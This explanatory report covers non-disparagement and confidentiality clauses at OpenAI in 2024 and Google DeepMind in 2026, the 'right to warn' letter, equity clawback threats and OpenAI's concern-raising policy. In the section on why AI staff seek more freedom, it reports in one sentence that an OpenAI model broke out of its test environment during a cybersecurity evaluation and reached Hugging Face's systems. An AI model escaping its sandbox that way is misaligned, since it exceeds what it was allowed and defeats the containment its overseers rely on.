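# Non-disparagement agreements at Google DeepMind (2026) and OpenAI (2024), and the "right to warn" letter

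## What do non-disparagement clauses forbid, and why do they matter at AI companies?

In a non-disparagement clause, one party to a contract promises not to criticise the other. In employment, the worker usually makes this promise to the company. It can cover opinions, true statements and facts that newspapers have already printed. Companies in many industries use such clauses, often when they settle a dispute or pay someone to leave. Two leading AI companies asked staff for a lifelong promise.

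In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The next month an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asked AI companies to give up agreements that block criticism about risk. Time counted thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In the autumn of 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned and criticised Google in public despite a lifelong non-disparagement clause in her employment contract. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026) reports that colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses.

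### Criticism and disclosure

People who work in technology often also sign a confidentiality agreement, or NDA (short for "non-disclosure agreement"), which is easy to confuse with a non-disparagement clause. An NDA is a promise not to reveal private information, such as source code, unreleased models or internal test results. It does not by itself forbid criticism, and it generally no longer covers information that has lawfully become public. A non-disparagement clause forbids remarks that put the company in a bad light, wherever the speaker got the facts.

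Suppose a former researcher tells an interviewer: "The company's published safety report is inadequate." The report is on the company's website. The researcher relies only on what anyone can see there, namely a chapter on cyberattacks and no chapter on biological weapons. Every fact is public, so the researcher breaches no duty of confidentiality. But the remark is a criticism, and it breaks a non-disparagement clause that covers criticism. Proving that the chapter is missing would not help, because the researcher promised not to criticise, which is a larger promise than not to lie. (Defamation law, by comparison, gives a company a remedy only against damaging falsehoods.)

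An insider might say, "Before release the company ran a second round of safety tests, which it never published, and the model passed them all." This is praise, so no non-disparagement clause forbids it, but it breaches a confidentiality agreement because it reveals private information. A worried insider is most likely to want to say, "The company ran a second round of tests, the model failed, and the published report leaves this out." That statement breaches both agreements, though whistleblower law may protect some statements of this kind whatever the contract says.

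Several press accounts of the DeepMind dispute confuse non-disparagement with non-disclosure. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* correctly describes a non-disparagement agreement but then reports that staff want "the NDA" out of their contracts. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, defines non-disparagement agreements as a bar on disclosing negative information, which leaves out opinions about public facts. The confusion arises partly because the initials fit both terms. Quartz, writing about OpenAI in 2024, spelled out "NDAs" as "non-disparagement agreements". The label was partly accurate for OpenAI, whose exit agreement contained both kinds of promise, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

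Non-disparagement and confidentiality are separate promises, so removing one leaves the other in force. If Google removed the non-disparagement clause from every contract, a DeepMind researcher could call the laboratory reckless but still could not disclose unreleased test results. The researcher could publish those results if Google waived confidentiality instead, but not if they made the company look bad.

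A contract can define "disparagement" more broadly than everyday English does. "Criticism is not disparagement," Liguori told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. That fits the ordinary meaning, since to disparage is to belittle, and a sober complaint about a safety report doesn't do that. But Steinhorn describes the DeepMind clause as a lifelong bar on sharing negative opinions. IT Brew (2024) noted that the exact boundaries of these clauses, and how far a company can enforce them, are often unclear. Hilton and colleagues asked companies to abandon any agreement that prohibits "disparagement" *or* criticism over risk-related concerns, so their request doesn't depend on how the word is defined.

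### Signing at hiring, signing at departure

A company can ask for the promise when it hires someone or when they leave. At hiring, the clause sits in the employment contract among terms on pay and holidays, and refusing it may mean losing the job. Many DeepMind staff signed theirs as a condition of employment, Wilkins reports. New recruits can't easily judge what they are giving up, since the things worth criticising may not have happened yet. Colleagues checked their contracts only after Liguori had left, which suggests that some of them had given the clause little thought when they signed. Google has said that new hires will no longer face restrictions after they leave, but existing contracts remain unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

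By the time employees leave, they know much better what they would be agreeing to keep quiet about. A non-disparagement promise made at this stage is usually part of a separation agreement, often together with a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer, for instance over unpaid wages or discrimination. The company ordinarily pays for both with severance money that it would not otherwise owe. The employee can turn the money down and keep the right to sue and to criticise.

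That bargain changes if the company can threaten to take away something the employee already owns. Business Insider explains that equity, a share in a company's value, often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and that staff accept a lower salary in the hope of a large gain later. They earn equity in instalments, and the portion they have earned is called vested equity. An engineer whose grant vests evenly over four years, and who leaves after three, has vested three quarters of it. People tend to think of vested equity as wages already paid. Clawback means that the company cancels it or takes it back. An employee who faces clawback for refusing to sign gains nothing new by signing and only avoids a loss. OpenAI's exit papers provided for this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) cites a message, seen by Bloomberg, in which the company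 told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so.

Former employees may find their equity hard to sell even if the company never cancels it. Equity in a private company generally does not trade on an exchange, so holders often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they can turn their equity into cash. If the company decides who may take part, it has power over former employees long after they leave.

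### Why AI staff ask for more freedom than most

In their 2024 letter, Hilton and colleagues argued that AI is a special case. AI companies know much that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The letter's signatories wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The companies also have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee them effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks involve conduct that is legal.

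During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current US law would have protected them, because they would have been reporting a danger rather than an offence. They add that Congress strengthened whistleblower protection in finance only after disasters, first the collapse of Enron and then the 2008 crisis.

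This argument is incomplete as a case against non-disparagement clauses in particular. If employees matter because of what they privately know, then they are kept quiet by their confidentiality agreements. Hilton and colleagues themselves objected to "broad confidentiality agreements", which they said "block us from voicing our concerns". The argument therefore doesn't explain why their first demand concerned disparagement.

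One answer, found in the third statement above, is that a warning about a hidden danger is nearly always a criticism too, so a company that allowed the disclosure but kept the non-disparagement clause could still object to the warning. Another is that an expert's judgment is useful even when it reveals no secrets. Someone who has spent years testing models can read a public safety report and see what is missing, and outsiders may well trust that person's assessment more than their own.

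Liguori's example shows how little a critic may need to reveal. She worked on electricity grids, but she objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, and to Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The press had covered both. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she left over current military contracts, not fears of an AI catastrophe. The claim that insiders see risks first is therefore only part of her case. The rest is the more general claim that people should be free to say what they think of a powerful employer's public conduct.

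A clause can also keep people quiet without any lawsuit. Liguori had always been prepared to be fired for her activism, but "being sued by Google is different", she told Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. An anonymous DeepMind employee told the Washington Post, in a remark Wilkins repeats, that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". The remark is an inference about Google's motive and does not establish it. The deterrent effect is easier to believe, because people of ordinary means must weigh the cost of a lawsuit as well as the chance of losing it.

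### What the companies gain

Employers have ordinary reasons for wanting departing staff to stay quiet, and the most familiar is to protect trade secrets. An AI researcher who joins a rival can bring knowledge of a valuable training method. Windows Central quotes a company statement defending DeepMind's non-competes, which are promises not to join a competitor for a set time. The statement says that the work is sensitive and the company has "legitimate interests" to protect. The concern is real, but it justifies a confidentiality agreement much better than a ban on criticism. Hilton and colleagues accepted the need to protect trade secrets in their letter, where they asked for open criticism only "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

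Protecting a company's reputation is a better reason for these clauses. The public tends to believe a former insider, and the company may be unable to respond without exposing private personnel matters or secrets. The critic may also have a competing interest. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked at OpenAI's direct competitor Anthropic, declared in the brief that chief executive Sam Altman was "a person of low integrity". An employer might reasonably want protection from remarks like that outside a courtroom. But Markov's declaration concerned whether Altman had misled staff about OpenAI's exit practices, a subject the public would want former employees to be free to discuss.

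When an employee and a company part on bad terms, both may also prefer a settlement in which each agrees to stop talking about the other. In May 2024, OpenAI said it would release former employees from their non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", in a statement carried by Quartz.

These reasons make a fair case for a clause that both parties negotiate, that binds both, or that one is paid to accept, but a much weaker case for a lifelong, one-sided promise in a standard contract. IT Brew noted that in 2023 the US labour board severely restricted such clauses even in severance deals, where the employee gets something in return, though not for supervisors. Google's public reply to its staff gives no further reason for the clause. The A.V. Club, citing the Washington Post, quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about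 safety and responsibility," which is hard to reconcile with having the clause at all.

### Main events, May 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Vox reports that OpenAI's exit agreement forbids criticism for life | Pixel Envy |
| 18 May 2024 | Altman says OpenAI never clawed back vested equity and will not do so | Business Insider |
| 22 May 2024 | Vox publishes leaked OpenAI documents that cast doubt on Altman's account | Business Insider |
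| 23 May 2024 | OpenAI releases most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses | Bloomberg |
| 4 June 2024 | Thirteen current and former AI company employees publish the "right to warn" letter | Hilton and colleagues |
| 11 April 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees file a brief in Musk's lawsuit | Fortune |
| May 2025 | Senator Chuck Grassley introduces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress | Sayidali and colleagues |
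| Late April 2026 | Google signs an AI contract with the Pentagon; over 600 employees had petitioned against the partnership | Breese |
| June 2026 | Grassley and Senator Chris Coons propose similar protections as an amendment to a defence bill | Sayidali and colleagues |
| 20 October 2026 | Liguori officially resigns from Google DeepMind | Breese |
| 3 November 2026 | The Washington Post reports the staff protest and an executive's promise not to enforce the clause against leavers | Ette Media |
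| 5 November 2026 | Press reports say Google will drop post-employment restrictions for new hires only | IBTimes UK |
| 1 December 2026 | DeepMind is reportedly looking to amend existing contracts, with a staff vote on a union ahead | Steinhorn |

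## What did OpenAI's exit papers say in 2024, and how could staff lose vested equity?

Departing OpenAI staff had to sign a document called a general release within 60 days of leaving, or they could lose all their vested equity. The release included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

The Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the arrangement on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Five days later, Vox published a second report by Piper along with leaked documents, including the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to a departing employee and the founding agreement of Aestas (2023), a holding company for staff equity. Readers can therefore check much of the reporting against the contracts, which are narrower than reported in a few places.

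### What staff owned

OpenAI's staff held profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares. PPUs are claims on part of the company's future profits. Vox reported that the company was then worth about $80 billion.

Under the Aestas agreement, a quarter of each grant vested on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly steps over the next three years. Staff who left lost any unvested equity, which is normal in the industry, but the controversy was about equity that had already vested.

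PPUs were hard to turn into money. The agreement opens by warning that the company "may never make a profit" and is free to reinvest its cash flow without any obligation to the holders. Holders could not transfer their units without the company's consent, and in practice they had to wait for OpenAI to organise a tender offer.

### How a missing signature cancelled the units

When employees resigned, OpenAI sent them a letter confirming their last day of employment. On that day, according to the letter, they became a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company. To keep their vested units, they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" of that change in status. OpenAI based this requirement on the employees' original grant agreements.

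Under section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement, a departing employee's units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" if the company did not receive a signed general release in time. The cancellation would take effect from the day the employee left, so they would also have to return any payments received on the units since then.

Suppose a researcher with vested units worth $1 million left on 1 March. If she signed by 30 April, she kept them. Otherwise, she lost them all, and the loss was backdated to 1 March. Under this section, neither the quality of her work nor her reason for leaving mattered.

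Section 7.5(c) describes the general release as an ordinary release of claims about matters up to the person's departure, so a recruit who read it could reasonably expect to sign only a waiver. But the section also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI write it. OpenAI could not use the release to take away a few listed rights, such as claims about events after the departure, but nothing on that list stopped it from adding new promises about what the leaver could say in future. A lawyer might well dispute that "form and substance" allowed this, but a leaver would have had to argue the point with their equity at stake.

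The release that OpenAI sent had 25 numbered paragraphs. Departing employees gave up claims for discrimination, unpaid bonuses, wrongful termination and retaliation against whistleblowers, among many others. In return, paragraph 1 offered only that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested" by the last day, with no severance pay.

Piper consulted four employment law experts about these terms and the company's conduct. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

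### What the leaver promised

In the non-disparagement clause, paragraph 14 of the release, the employee agreed not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or a long list of people connected with it, including its officers, directors, employees and investors. OpenAI made no matching promise about the employee. The paragraph has no end date, so Piper could report that it bound people for life.

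Paragraph 14 of the agreement covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so Piper's statement that it forbade former staff to criticise the company is slightly too broad. A former employee who pointed out a flaw in an OpenAI paper at a seminar could argue that the remark was ordinary science. That argument would be much harder to make after telling a newspaper that OpenAI was careless about safety, because such a warning is meant to make people trust the company less. The former employee would also have to argue the case in private arbitration in San Francisco, and the loser generally paid the winner's legal costs.

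Paragraph 5 of the release still let former staff give information to federal and state agencies and take part in their investigations, though they gave up any money they might win by doing so. Paragraph 14 preserved the rights that US labour law does not let employees sign away, including the right to act together with colleagues over working conditions. The papers therefore restricted speaking in public much more than speaking to a regulator.

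Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms of the release "completely confidential", "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of them talked. According to Piper, merely acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Paragraph 10 is slightly narrower than that. It covers the terms and the settlement amount, so someone who said only "I signed an exit agreement" might have been safe, while someone who said "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" would have disclosed a term.

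Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were content or contractually bound to stay silent. Piper's first article started from this uncertainty. In the week it appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team working on how to control far more capable AI, both resigned. Leike announced his departure with only the words "I resigned", and former colleagues offered no explanation. The exit terms plausibly explain the general quiet, but they don't explain Leike's brief silence well, because he publicly criticised the company's safety culture on the day the article came out.

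Former employees who signed kept their units on condition that they stayed quiet indefinitely, while those who refused faced losing them after 60 days. Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI established that someone who signed had broken the non-disparagement or secrecy terms, it could recover whatever it had given under the agreement, expressly including equity, along with damages and legal fees.

### Seven days to decide

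Paragraph 24 made the release void unless the employee signed it within seven days, although the covering letter allowed 60. Missing the seven-day deadline did not in itself cancel anything, but it left the employee without a valid document to sign and dependent on OpenAI to issue another before the 60 days ran out.

When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, OpenAI's representatives said that the release "requires your signature within 7 days", according to emails that Vox reviewed. When a second employee asked for two more weeks, they replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

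Employees had only a week to find a lawyer, have the long contract reviewed, and decide about a sum that might exceed everything else they owned. Yet the release also had them acknowledge that they were signing "without any duress" and had either taken legal advice or chosen not to. Vox found that most of the former employees signed.

### The power over tender offers

One former employee turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent new papers with a different threat: without a signature, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other equity sales the company might arrange.

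Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement let the holding company's manager, which was itself an OpenAI company, set the time, price and number of units for sale in each tender offer. The manager also chose "the unitholders and purchasers who may participate in the Tender Offer", and this power did not depend on the 60-day rule.

For the researcher with $1 million in units, exclusion would have been milder than cancellation. She would still own the units, which would pay her something if OpenAI ever distributed profits, and the company could let her sell later. Until then, she could not sell them, or give them away without consent. Vox pointed out that OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

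The threat of exclusion from tender offers could also last for years. Signing ended the risk of having units cancelled for refusing, but anyone who still held units needed the company's goodwill at every offer. Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but it did not address someone who had refused to sign, which was the situation the new papers dealt with. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

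The agreement also let OpenAI buy out a withdrawn member at any time for what the agreement calls fair market value. Under section 7.5(d), the company could reduce a member's vested equity to zero if it removed them on certain listed grounds, which do not include ordinary dismissal. Vox overstated this clause when it reported that the company could, at its sole discretion, do this to any employee it terminated. But one listed ground is a good-faith finding by the company that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. OpenAI might have tried to apply that ground to a damaging public critic, so former staff had some reason to worry about the clause.

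### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He came to think the company was moving recklessly, and in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety". He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers. He later helped organise the "right to warn" letter.

Kokotajlo put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million in a June 2024 New York Times story, which the NZ Herald also ran. TIME put it at about $2 million. PPUs had no open market, so any figure is an estimate and a gap this size is unsurprising. The lower figure is better to use because it comes from Kokotajlo himself.

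The New York Times reported that the equity was "the vast majority" of Kokotajlo's net worth. He wrote in an online discussion that it was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth, with the equity included in the total. If $1.7 million was 85 per cent, the family would have had roughly $2 million if he signed, and $300,000 if he refused and the company carried out its threat.

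By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its secrets because the confidentiality agreement from his first day there still applied. He wrote at the time that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future but was not yet sure what he would say. He was ready to give up most of his family's money to keep that right, even though he could not yet judge its value. Most people in the same position understandably signed, including some who may have had serious worries about the company.

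Accounts differ on whether Kokotajlo lost the equity. Piper first reported that he had to surrender it. The New York Times later described him as "prepared to forfeit" it, which is probably more accurate. He left in April, so his 60 days could not have run out before the end of May. On 23 May, in the message that Bloomberg reviewed, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". If the company did as it said, he did not lose his units.

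OpenAI is not known to have cancelled any former employee's vested units. After Piper's first article appeared, a spokesperson told her that the company had never done so and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

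OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's units, but we can't infer much from that about how much pressure people were under. Nearly everyone signed, and OpenAI had no reason to cancel the units of those who did.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

On 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He called it embarrassing and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Documents published four days later cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because he had signed one of them.

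| Document | Date | Signed by | Relevant terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement | 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive (three signatures) | Cancels vested units if there is no release within 60 days; gives the manager control of tender offers |
| Exit letter from OpenAI | 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people; Jason Kwon, general counsel | Tells leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units |
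| General release | 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer, according to Vox | Contains the non-disparagement and secrecy promises; offers only the leaver's own vested units in return |

Altman signed for the company, and his signatures prove that he approved the power to cancel vested units, thirteen months before he said he had not known. They do not prove that he had read or remembered the clause, which is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, or that he knew what OpenAI was using it for. Section 7.5(c) mentions a release of claims but not criticism. The promise not to criticize the company is in the general release, which carries Lightcap's name.

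What the agreement shows about Altman also depends heavily on what he meant by "this". If he meant that he had not known OpenAI could cancel vested equity, the agreement is strong evidence that he should have known, and some evidence that he did. If he meant that he had not known staff were using the threat on people who were leaving, his signatures are barely relevant. Gizmodo reported that the documents "suggest Altman did know", but a signature can't establish that. Vox more carefully wrote that they "complicate" the leaders' claims.

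The evidence about Kwon is stronger. The letter with his signature is short, and its sentence about losing units is in plain English. Kwon was also the company's most senior lawyer. In an internal message leaked to Vox, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay "is on me". Lightcap signed exit papers with the old terms as late as 29 April 2024, so if Kwon's rough date is right, OpenAI was still issuing them after it had noticed the problem.

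The papers offer some support for the more innocent explanation, that executives signed standard forms without reading them closely. Two paragraphs of the release are "intentionally left blank", and paragraph 11 refers to a non-competition obligation that appears nowhere else in the document. Both look like leftovers from a template.

But carelessness with a template can't explain the emails. OpenAI's representatives told departing employees that their equity was at risk, and when one of them sought legal advice, the company replaced that threat with a different one. Someone at OpenAI understood how these threats put pressure on people. The published documents don't identify that person or show whether Altman was told.

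Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have ended up in the holding company's agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress caused but did not directly answer. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's signatures contradicted his public statement.

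## How did OpenAI change its terms, and what did it leave in place?

Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel vested equity and released most former staff from their promise not to criticise the company. A month later it relaxed its rules on selling equity. It kept the non-disparagement promises that bound both sides, and it kept its confidentiality agreements for everyone.

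OpenAI made some of these changes in public statements, some in notices to individuals and some by altering documents, and each gives different protection to people relying on it. A public statement doesn't change signed contracts, though a company that goes back on one suffers embarrassment. Someone who has received a notice can present it in a dispute. Altering a document changes what future leavers sign but does nothing for people who signed the old version.

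### Altman's post and the notice to former staff

In a public post on 18 May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI would not claw back vested equity from people who refused to sign a separation agreement or a non-disparagement agreement. He added, in a passage that IT Brew quoted, that the threat "should never have been something we had in any documents or communication". People who had just left could now refuse to sign with less fear. Those who had already signed gained less, because Altman did not release them from their promise, though he invited any who were worried to contact him. He did not mention tender offers.

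On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former staff that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg reported that it told current staff about the change too. In a statement the same day, the company said it would remove the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and release former employees from their non-disparagement promises unless those promises were mutual.

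In a mutual agreement, OpenAI also promises not to disparage the departing employee. The standard release was one-sided, so the exception did not apply to people who signed only that. Employees normally have to negotiate to get a promise from the company in return, so senior people are the most likely to have one. They also know the most about how OpenAI's leaders make decisions. The exception is reasonable in that these people got something for their silence and may want to keep it. But OpenAI could have let each of them choose to end both promises, and its statement did not offer that choice.

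OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees, but did not say who made up the rest. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from mid-2024, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to "warrant canaries", statements that a company has never received a secret demand for customer data, which it takes down if it receives one. If all former employees who were free to speak said so, the silence of the others would suggest that they were still bound. But silence is weak evidence, because plenty of people who are free to criticise an old employer don't want to discuss it. One participant in the online discussion had been in touch with about half a dozen former staff, who all said OpenAI had released them.

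### New rules for selling equity

In June 2024, OpenAI changed its rules for tender offers in a document shared through the software it used to administer staff equity, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Before then, former employees typically sold months after current staff, and in at least two offers they could sell only a fifth as much. OpenAI excluded former employees who worked for competitors.

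The new policy gave everyone the same sales limit, but current staff would come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. In December 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that about 400 current and former employees could take part and that the equity eligible for sale was worth $2 billion. If every holder had tried to sell everything, former staff would have been unable to sell the $400 million above SoftBank's limit.

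| Rule | Before June 2024 | Policy of June 2024 | SoftBank sale, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a current employee could sell | $10 million in at least two offers | Same limit for all | $10 million, guaranteed |
| Most a former employee could sell | $2 million in the same offers | Same limit for all | $10 million, of which $2 million guaranteed |
| Former staff at competitors | Excluded | Included | Apparently eligible |
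| Source | CNBC | CNBC | Goldman |

Former staff were now guaranteed the chance to sell at least $2 million in units, which had previously been their maximum. This fully solved the problem for the researcher with $1 million in units, since she could sell all of them. A former employee with $10 million could count on selling only a fifth. Whether they could sell more would depend on demand, not on what they had said about the company.

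OpenAI also promised in June not to enforce any provision that let it buy people out at fair market value against their will, and to revise its documents to match. CNBC reported no similar promise to rewrite the clause that let the holding company's manager choose who took part in a tender offer. Former staff got a better policy on participation, but a company can reverse a policy more easily than a contract.

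The June document did not mention donations. OpenAI had sometimes let current staff donate vested equity to charity, with tax benefits, and had told people that donation rounds would probably be open only to active employees. It later let former staff donate too, according to *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*, which summarizes an article by Field.

### The complaint to the SEC

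In June 2024, before the press reported the new tender rules, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets and pays rewards for useful tips. Their lawyer explained in Kohn (2024), *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, that they wanted a full investigation of OpenAI's agreements and of any misconduct the agreements had kept staff from reporting. On 1 July they also wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. Republican senator Chuck Grassley's office shared a copy of the letter with the press, as AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports.

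They alleged in the letter that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that OpenAI made its agreements secret and had staff give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

The exit papers that Vox published support the allegations about secrecy and rewards. They don't support the one about consent, because paragraph 5 of the release expressly let departing employees give information to government agencies. But the whistleblowers also complained about other agreements, including contracts people signed to join OpenAI, so the consent requirement may have been in one of those.

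OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard papers before the letter. The whistleblowers still wanted the SEC to act, partly as a warning to other AI companies. They asked it to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). In The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

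### Congress asks, and OpenAI answers

Members of Congress pressed OpenAI during the same weeks. Warren and Trahan (2024), a Democratic senator and a Democratic representative, raised the non-disparagement clauses in a letter to Altman. On 22 July five members of the US Senate (2024), four Democrats and an independent, sent him twelve questions, mostly about safety and security. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would remove any other provision that could penalise public critics, such as by excluding them from tender offers.

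Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreement was mutual, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. On the other provisions, the company answered that it had never cancelled vested equity, had confirmed in messages in May and July that it would not, and had updated its documents. But the senators had asked about blocking equity sales, not cancelling equity. OpenAI's June policy offered a good answer to that question, but the company didn't give it, so the senators still had no commitment to remove the power to block sales.

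OpenAI's public statements described the change more broadly than Kwon's letter did. A day after the letter, Altman posted that the company had "voided" non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with the provisions that allowed it to cancel vested equity. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, went further in The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024), saying that OpenAI had done so "for all current and former employees back in May". Her statement contradicts the exception for mutual agreements. Kwon's letter is more reliable because it was a formal answer to senators and it matches the May statement, so a former executive with a mutual agreement would be unwise to rely on what Bourgeois said.

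Within two days, OpenAI described the same change both as voiding a term and as promising not to enforce it. A void term has no legal effect, but a term the company only promises not to enforce is still in the signed contract, and the former employee depends on the company keeping its word.

In a letter of 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for documents that could settle such questions. He requested copies of any revised employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements by 15 August. He also asked for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and of whether OpenAI had allowed it. Those records would have been a check on the whistleblowers' allegation about consent. His staff had spoken to OpenAI's twice in July to ask for records, and his spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had not yet provided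 the agreements. Bourgeois replied that OpenAI had updated its documents, but that claim can't be checked without the documents themselves.

### The policy on raising concerns

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal policy on raising concerns, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies and had pressed those companies to publish such policies.

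Under the three-page policy from OpenAI (2024), staff could take a concern to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an "Integrity Line" that accepted anonymous reports. The company promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded. It also forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter and stated that anyone could report to government agencies.

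The policy worked best for someone reporting a breach of the rules. OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct, and its examples of AI safety concerns were violations of law, regulation or company policy. Concerns about business decisions, including research plans and product launches, went to the teams responsible for those decisions. The Washington Post had reported in July that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model into a week to meet a launch date, though the company denied cutting corners. If an engineer thought a week was too short but could not point to a broken rule, the complaint might well have gone to the people running the launch. OpenAI could also decide case by case whether to tell the engineer the result.

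On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced this policy with a version that largely fixes that problem (OpenAI, 2026). An "AI Safety Concern" is now any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The engineer no longer needs to allege a violation and can go to the Compliance team, which consults experts on the subject. Compliance may conclude that the right people made the decision with enough information, or it may refer the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee.

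OpenAI says explicitly that this review is not a formal investigation. The firmest deadlines, an acknowledgement within two working days and an update within 30 days, are in the policy's section on misconduct. Someone who raises a safety concern can expect only to be told when the review is over.

Staff may now report to outside authorities, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. The policy gives no general permission to speak to the press or the public, and it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. Only the appendix for the European Union mentions that the law may protect public disclosure, in limited circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public. The same appendix extends protection to former employees. The policy has no entry for the United Kingdom, although the country has its own law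 on protected disclosures.

AIWI judged that the new version addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations significantly or partly, and called it the most comprehensive policy published by any leading AI company. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind had not published one. But AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's text that clearly made the promise against retaliation binding beyond what the law already required. That is a serious weakness in the United States, where most technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. AIWI also found no way to appeal, and advised anyone with a high-stakes concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally. The Information noted that OpenAI and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

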